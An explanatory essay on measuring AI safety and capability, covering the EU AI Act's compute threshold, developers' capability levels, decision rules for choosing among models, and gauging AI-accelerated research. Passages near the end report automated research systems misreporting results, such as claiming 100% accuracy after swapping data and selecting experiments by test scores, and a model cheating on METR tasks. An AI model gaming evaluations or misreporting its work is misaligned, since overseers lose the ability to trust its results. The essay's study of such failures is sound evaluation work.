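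The correlation between safety and capability is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether a company's safety work succeeded. One remedy is to compare a model's safety score with the score its capability would predict. Suppose models of a certain capability usually give safe answers to 80% of test requests, and a new one gives them to 88%. The extra eight points are better evidence of successful safety work than the 88% itself. This comparison requires a lot of data, though. If the correlation is 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores, and part of the remaining 19% is noise.

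The correlation can also be reversed, because some dangers grow with capability. The same progress that helps a model avoid accidents can help it attack a network. A safety score that combined accidents with potential for misuse might stay the same while accidents became rarer and misuse more dangerous, so evaluators should report the two separately.

### Training compute in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have to decide which models should carry extra legal duties without waiting for a trial or a benchmark. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Under the current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. A common rule of thumb estimates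 training FLOP as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens of training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the cutoff at about 17 trillion tokens.

Providers of models above the cutoff must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

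AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities, not as a danger in itself. It also notes that people may learn a model's full range of capabilities only after its release. Developers know the compute before training starts because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, training takes a lot of planning and companies set aside the computing power in advance. The Act therefore gives them no more than two weeks to notify the authorities once they know that a model will cross the cutoff.

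The cutoff creates a presumption that the provider or the European Commission can overturn. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite exceeding the cutoff. The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), only one of the annex's criteria is connected to compute.

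Training ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the cutoff. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because the annex names biological sequences as an example of a relevant input and output type. A specialist model may be dangerous in one field with far less training than a chatbot needs to perform well across many fields. The annex lets the Commission designate such a model, but only if somebody notices it and argues for designation.

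Critics object that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed every year, a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would take an eighth of that three years later, and new models with the same capability would fall below the cutoff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It also describes how developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, or improve an existing model by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), typically with less than 1% of the original compute.

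A model can also become more capable after training if its users run it with more computing power. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares several countries' compute rules and finds that none imposes duties based on this use of compute. It suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in a design that reasons for longer or tries many times. AISI's cyber results support the general point, though not that ratio. Mythos Preview got further into the simulated attack when it was allowed more tokens, with no change in its training compute.

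Defenders of the cutoff accept much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that compute is an easy but imperfect way to identify models that might be dangerous and deserve closer attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as an initial filter. On this view, the cutoff only has to select models for capability tests, which can then identify the dangerous ones. The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, though the text of July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵.

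This reply is much stronger for false alarms than for misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers release 200 models, ten of which are dangerous, and the cutoff selects 30, including nine of the dangerous ones. Providers of the 21 harmless models do some unnecessary work, but the closer look can clear their models. The tenth dangerous model never gets that look unless the Commission designates it. If algorithms improve and the cutoff selects only five of the ten, better capability tests won't find the other five, because nobody is required to run the tests on them. Lowering the cutoff would catch more of the dangerous models but also select more harmless ones.

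The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. A model that equals the best of three years ago may no longer qualify, even if it could still do as much damage. This makes sense if society has had time to prepare for the older capabilities, for example by repairing the software flaws that such models can find, but it makes less sense for biological weapons, which remain just as deadly when newer models can design worse ones.

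### Capability levels in developers' frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set cutoffs on what a model can do. OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, for example, depends on a model's ability to attack well-defended systems. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with making known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones that could do far more damage.

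These levels measure danger much more directly than a count of arithmetic operations does. A small model that could design a new pathogen would reach CB-2 however little compute its developer had used. But two people can check a compute figure against the same records and get the same answer, whereas they may disagree about whether help is "significant" or a system "well-defended". The person deciding also usually works for the company that wants to sell the model.

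More data doesn't always settle such disagreements. If AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task, one assessor could call that significant, while another could point out that hardly anyone finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices is meaningful. AISI's simulations are similarly limited as evidence about "Critical". A model that completed The Last Ones in ten out of ten attempts would not have shown that it can attack a well-defended system, because the simulation has no defenders.

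A company could replace the words with numbers, such as a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe per year. But according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system meets the standard. A numerical limit would also be hard to apply, since evaluators can't observe the yearly chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

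Whether the cutoff is a number or a description, someone must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete The Last Ones more than half the time. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of 26%, and the older version in three of ten, which is compatible with a true rate of 65%. A developer that adds the safeguards only when the evidence proves that a model is above the cutoff would add them to neither version, while one that adds them unless the evidence rules this out would add them to both.

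## Deciding with several measures

A developer deciding whether to release a model has test scores, prices, error rates and the opinions of its own staff, as well as the result of one simulated attack. No general method turns all of these into a decision, but the developer can drop the weakest measures and check how much its decision depends on how it combines the rest.

### Testing a measure before using it

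*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, by the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Robin Gregory, gives five tests of a good measure. Suppose a government official wants to judge how much AI is speeding up research by looking at the share of a company's new code that an AI model wrote. The table below phrases each test as a question and applies it to that measure.

| Test | Question | Share of new code written by AI |
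|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Would two people get the same figure from the same facts? | Only if they agree on how to count code that a person edited or later deleted |
| Comprehensive | Does the measure cover the whole range of outcomes that matter? | No, because it omits ideas, experiments and checking, and can't go above 100% |
| Direct | Does it describe the objective itself? | No, because code is only one of the things that research needs |
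| Operational | Can people obtain the figure and use it in a decision? | Mostly, since companies keep records of changes to their code |
| Understandable | Will readers know what a value means? | Partly, since some may think that 90% makes research ten times as fast |

The measure's upper limit may be the worst problem for this official. Once AI writes all the code, research could become twice or ten times as fast and the measure would not change.

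The official could instead ask researchers how long their work would have taken without AI. That is much more direct, but nobody can observe that time, and two researchers might estimate it very differently. NASA (2010), in a handbook on decisions under risk, describes the same dilemma in measuring a project's support among the people it affects. A manager can rate their support on a five-point scale, which is direct, but another manager might give a different rating. Or the manager can count how many of them attend the project's meetings, which anyone can check, but attendance may not match support. According to the handbook, measures that are both indirect and subjective are of little use.

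A set of measures can be poor even if each one is good. The handbook warns against objectives that overlap or assume a particular solution. "Minimize slag formation", for example, makes sense only for solid-fuel rockets. An AI buyer who cares about cost and waiting time would make a similar mistake by scoring models on how little reasoning they write out.

### Four models and five rules

Suppose the insurance company now has four models to choose from and has tested each on 1,000 claims.

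| Invented figures | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% | 88% | 83% |
| Harmful errors per 1,000 tasks | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost per task | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.25 |

Five reasonable rules lead to different results.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the most accurate model with no more than two harmful errors | C |
| Take the first model tested that beats the present software | D, if the company tests it first |
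| Remove any model that another one beats on every measure | A, B and C remain |
| Convert everything to money, with a correct claim worth $5 and a harmful error costing $20 | A |
| Require a written argument that losses will stay below $50,000 a month | B |

The first rule sets a limit on one measure and optimizes another, so its result depends on the limit. The company buys B if it allows only one harmful error and A if it allows five. The rule also ignores cost, so the company pays more than twice as much for C as it would for B. It could add a price limit, but Hitch warned against criteria that need one constraint after another.

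Minimum requirements work best when narrowly missing them is much worse than meeting them. In NASA's example of a mission to another planet, the launch window closes after 55 months, so launching slightly late would be as bad as not launching. The mission also aims to keep the chance of contaminating the planet with radioactive material to 0.1% or less. A chance of 0.11% would be only slightly worse, so a planner might reasonably accept it in return for a large benefit elsewhere. The company's limit on harmful errors is more like the contamination goal.

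The next rule is satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Schwarz and colleagues explain that a satisficer sets a good-enough level for each goal and looks for an option that reaches every level, often just an improvement on current practice. Suppose the company's present software is 80% accurate, makes six harmful errors per 1,000 tasks and costs 40 cents a task. D is better on all three measures, so the company buys it without finding out that B is better still.

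Whether the company should have kept looking depends on how much it will use the model. If a harmful error costs $300, B is worth 70 cents more per claim than D. That comes to $7,000 a month for an office with 10,000 monthly claims, which would easily pay for another test, but only $70 for an office with 100.

The models that survive the third rule form the Pareto frontier. The rule removes D because B is more accurate, cheaper and makes fewer harmful errors. It needs no weights, so people who disagree about the value of accuracy can still agree to drop D. But it doesn't choose among the other three, and it becomes less useful as evaluators add measures. If the results of 20 models on one measure are unrelated to their results on the others, about four models survive on average with two measures, seven with three and eleven with four. Fewer survive if the measures tend to agree. The rule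 can also remove the wrong model if the table leaves something out. For example, D might be the only model that runs on the company's own computers.

### Weights and how much they matter

The fourth rule is to give each measure an explicit weight. In a sensitivity analysis, evaluators repeat the calculation with different weights to see whether the choice changes. Here the two uncertain values are the benefit of a correct claim and the damage from a harmful error.

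| Best model | Error costs $20 | Error costs $300 | Error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claim worth $5 | A | B | B |
| Correct claim worth $20 | A | C | B |

If an error costs $20 or $1,000, the company can stop arguing about the value of a claim, because both claim values lead to the same choice. If an error costs $300, it needs a better estimate of that value. If a claim is worth $5, C is not the best choice at any error cost, because it costs 25 cents more per task than B and its extra accuracy is worth only 20 cents. The company had chosen C because of its limit of two harmful errors, without comparing those two amounts.

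Schwarz and colleagues note that many analysts use weighted scores for preliminary screening but think the final choice requires other methods, especially when it is political. One reason is that decision-makers may not realize they have an objective until they are forced to choose. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the analyst present rankings under several criteria and explain which option each priority favours. The company's analyst could say that at $5 a claim, A is the best buy if a harmful error costs less than $50, and B is otherwise. The managers then only have to decide whether a harmful error would cost their business less than $50.

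Some recent methods combine several of these rules. *ML Compass* (Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum standards for qualities such as safety, estimates the frontier between capability and cost, and learns from past interactions what users value. It then looks for the best combination that the frontier allows and recommends an available model. In the paper's mathematical model, the best combination leaves some qualities at the required minimum, pushes some to the maximum and puts the rest in between. Raising a minimum that this combination only just meets also changes the best levels of the other qualities, so a safety rule can have unintended drawbacks.

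Digalakis and colleagues tried the method on general conversation and health advice, and its recommendations could differ materially from rankings by capability alone. This is evidence that costs and minimum standards matter, but weaker evidence that the recommended models are better choices, because the method ranks models by predicted value, which depends on the measures and past outcomes used to predict it.

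### A written argument instead of a score

The fifth rule is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long used safety cases for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants.

The insurance company might require a case that a model won't lose more than $50,000 a month through harmful errors. Suppose it processes 10,000 claims a month and staff check every payment above $1,000, so no single error can cost more than that. B made one harmful error in 1,000 tests, which gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 4.7 per 1,000. At that rate, B would make 47 errors a month and lose at most $47,000. C made two errors, so its bound is about 6.3 per 1,000 and its losses could reach $63,000. The tests therefore support the case for B but not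 yet for C. If C made eight errors in 4,000 tests, which is the same rate, its bound would fall to about 3.6 per 1,000 and it would also meet the requirement.

This arithmetic is only part of the argument. The writer also has to argue that the test claims resemble real ones, that staff check the large payments, and that errors cost only money. A reviewer who discovers that customers send photographs of handwritten forms can reject the assumption that the test claims resemble real ones, and with it the case, however careful the calculation was. None of the other rules would have required anyone to write down that assumption.

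Someone still has to judge whether the argument in a safety case is convincing. The writer often works for the company that wants to use or sell the system, and may leave out a danger without noticing. A safety case also can only show whether an option is acceptable. If both B and C passed, the company would still need another rule to choose between them.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

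Governments and AI companies want to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, since rapid acceleration could leave little time to deal with new dangers. In 2026, Anthropic measured the share of its code that Claude writes and the share of its research that Claude "leads". It also found no sustained twofold acceleration of its research as a whole.

Even very high values of the first two measures would be compatible with that finding. Take an invented laboratory where a project used to need 100 days: 30 for writing code, 40 for running experiments, and 30 for choosing questions and checking results. AI now writes 90% of the code, and the coding takes six days instead of 30. The project takes 76 days, so it is 1.3 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 70 days, or 1.4 times as fast. The general formula is:

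speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. To double the laboratory's speed, AI would have to save 50 days, which it can't do without speeding up the experiments or the thinking about them.

The share of research that AI leads is closer to the objective than the share of code, but it depends on how people count the research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks that would take its staff 1,000 days in total. AI leads 30 of them, each of which would take the staff two days. Even if AI completes all 30 without help, it saves the staff only 60 days, or 6% of the work. The measure can also understate AI's contribution, because AI may save a great deal of time on tasks that a person leads. Both shares would also rise if AI did extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, even though that work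 might not shorten any project.

Outside researchers usually can't see inside a company, but they can count activity in public software projects. A pull request is a proposed change that other programmers review before accepting it, and a release is a version made available to users. In another invented example, a group of projects receives 100 pull requests a month, accepts them all and produces ten releases. AI doubles the number of pull requests to 200, but the reviewers can handle only 120. If each release still contains ten changes, releases rise from ten to twelve. Pull requests have increased by 100% and releases by 20%. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that users got anything they needed.

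The kind of work matters too. Naam estimates that models at OpenAI and Google were reliable only on research tasks that take people minutes. A researcher who divides a project into tasks that short could have AI write most of the code and still spend days planning the tasks and fitting the results together. AI has also done better at improving systems whose results a computer can score, as at Amazon, than at designing new evaluations for METR.

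Faster output can come with worse research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers. The systems were given data in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were deliberately wrong, so honest accuracy should not have been much above 80% or 70%. In three of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. It had often replaced the data with its own or used only part of it, and the finished papers sometimes omitted this. Measuring research by the number of papers would have counted these as progress.

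| Measure | Objective it is closest to | Why it can rise when research is not twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Less coding work for staff | Coding is only part of a project |
| Share of research led by AI | Delegating whole tasks | The delegated tasks may be short |
| Pull requests | More proposed changes to software | Reviewers may not keep up |
| Software releases | More finished software | The new versions may be minor |
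| Expert ratings of results | Useful new knowledge | Better results may take just as long |
| Estimated acceleration | Faster progress overall | It may rise by less than a factor of two |

A manager deciding how many programmers to hire could start with the share of code. A government worried about runaway progress needs the last measure, which is the hardest to check because it requires an estimate of how long the same research would have taken without AI, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic's finding is also compatible with considerable acceleration. Research that is consistently 1.5 times as fast makes 18 months' progress in a year.

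Waiting for a sustained increase in research speed delays the response. If a government acts only once research has been twice as fast for six months, those months will already have brought a year's worth of progress at the old speed. The government might therefore use the share of research that AI leads as an early warning and investigate more closely when that share rises quickly, without treating it as proof of acceleration.

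### Choosing which results to report

Someone with many measures can publish only the flattering results. If an evaluator compares two equally good models on ten independent measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one difference will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 measures the chance is 64%. A company that reports only the significant difference can mislead readers without publishing a false number.

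Luo and colleagues tested whether automated research systems report only the metric that makes their results look better. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers gave the systems two equally reasonable metrics, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They then put errors into the test labels so that one metric would come out lower than the other.

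They found no evidence that either system did so deliberately. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on the order of the metrics in its instructions. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the errors made it the lower one. When the colour metric came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and used something else, such as a metric of its own. These choices were more arbitrary than dishonest, but a reader of the finished paper would have had trouble telling the difference.

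The systems were less careful when they chose which experiment to report. Researchers normally compare versions of a method on validation data and keep separate test data for one final check, because choosing by test results makes the winner look better than it is. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five completed experiments and asked it to pick the best in each set. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged.

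| Experiment chosen, 200 trials each | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst on validation data | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best on validation data | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst on validation data | 0% | 49% |

Both systems therefore chose partly by test results, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. Both are open-source systems from 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones. But automation increases the opportunity to choose this way, since a system that can run hundreds of experiments has hundreds of results to choose from.

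Publishing a project's code and logs with the paper can make flaws easier to find. Luo and colleagues had an AI model look for four kinds of flaw in automated research, with equal numbers of flawed and sound projects. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and the logs of every step. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct, so a person would have to check them.

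### When another measure is worth its cost

Extra measures take time and money, especially when they involve people or rare events. Before adding one, an evaluator can ask whether any plausible result from it would change the decision. The NASA handbook calls this a test of importance. It warns that measures that each fail the test may still matter together, so evaluators should repeat the test as they learn more.

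At $5 a claim and $300 an error, B is worth 35 cents more per task than C. A more precise study of running costs might shift that difference by a few cents, which is too little to change the company's choice. The company should first pay for a study of whether its test claims resemble real ones, because that might change the choice.

More results can also leave a decision-maker no better informed. A minister who receives 40 charts about a model may remember only the most alarming one, or pick whichever supports a decision already made. Schwarz and colleagues recommend choosing carefully what to present and providing the rest only on request. This choice gives the analyst a good deal of power, so the full results should at least be available to others who might choose differently.

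### Fixing the criteria in advance

An evaluator can prevent much selective reporting by choosing the measures and the decision rule before seeing any results. In the trial of AI help for laboratory novices, for example, the researchers committed to a main outcome in advance, and the group with AI turned out to have no advantage on it. Without that commitment, they could have led with the group's better results at growing cells. Ish and colleagues advise choosing metrics even earlier, before building the system.

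However, criteria set in advance can go out of date before anyone uses them. A developer that promised in 2025 to judge its next model by SWE-bench Verified would have been committed to a test that OpenAI found seriously flawed in February 2026. Models can also do things that the criteria don't cover. Ish and colleagues recommend re-evaluating systems regularly because the world around them keeps changing, but every revision is another chance to choose a convenient measure.

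The timing of a change matters. Suppose the insurance company has promised to use 1,000 typed claims, and then customers start sending photographs. Keeping the old test would be honest but of little use. If the company switches to photographs only after seeing its favourite model do badly on typed claims, the promise would be worthless. The company could instead ask someone who hasn't seen any scores to choose the new claims, and run both tests on every model for a while. That costs more, but it lets readers see how much of any change in the ranking came from the new test.

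Some parts of a criterion also stay useful longer than others. The company will probably care about wrongful payments for years, while a particular set of test claims may be useful for only months. It could therefore commit to the objective and the largest loss it will accept, and set a date for reviewing the tests.

Unforeseen behaviour is harder to plan for. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, METR kept its usual rule of counting cheating as failure, but also published the much longer horizons from the other two ways of counting. Readers could see the result under the usual rule and how much it depended on that rule. A developer that had promised to restrict any model with a horizon above 24 hours would still have had to decide what to do, because Sol was below that limit under the usual rule and far above it under the other two.
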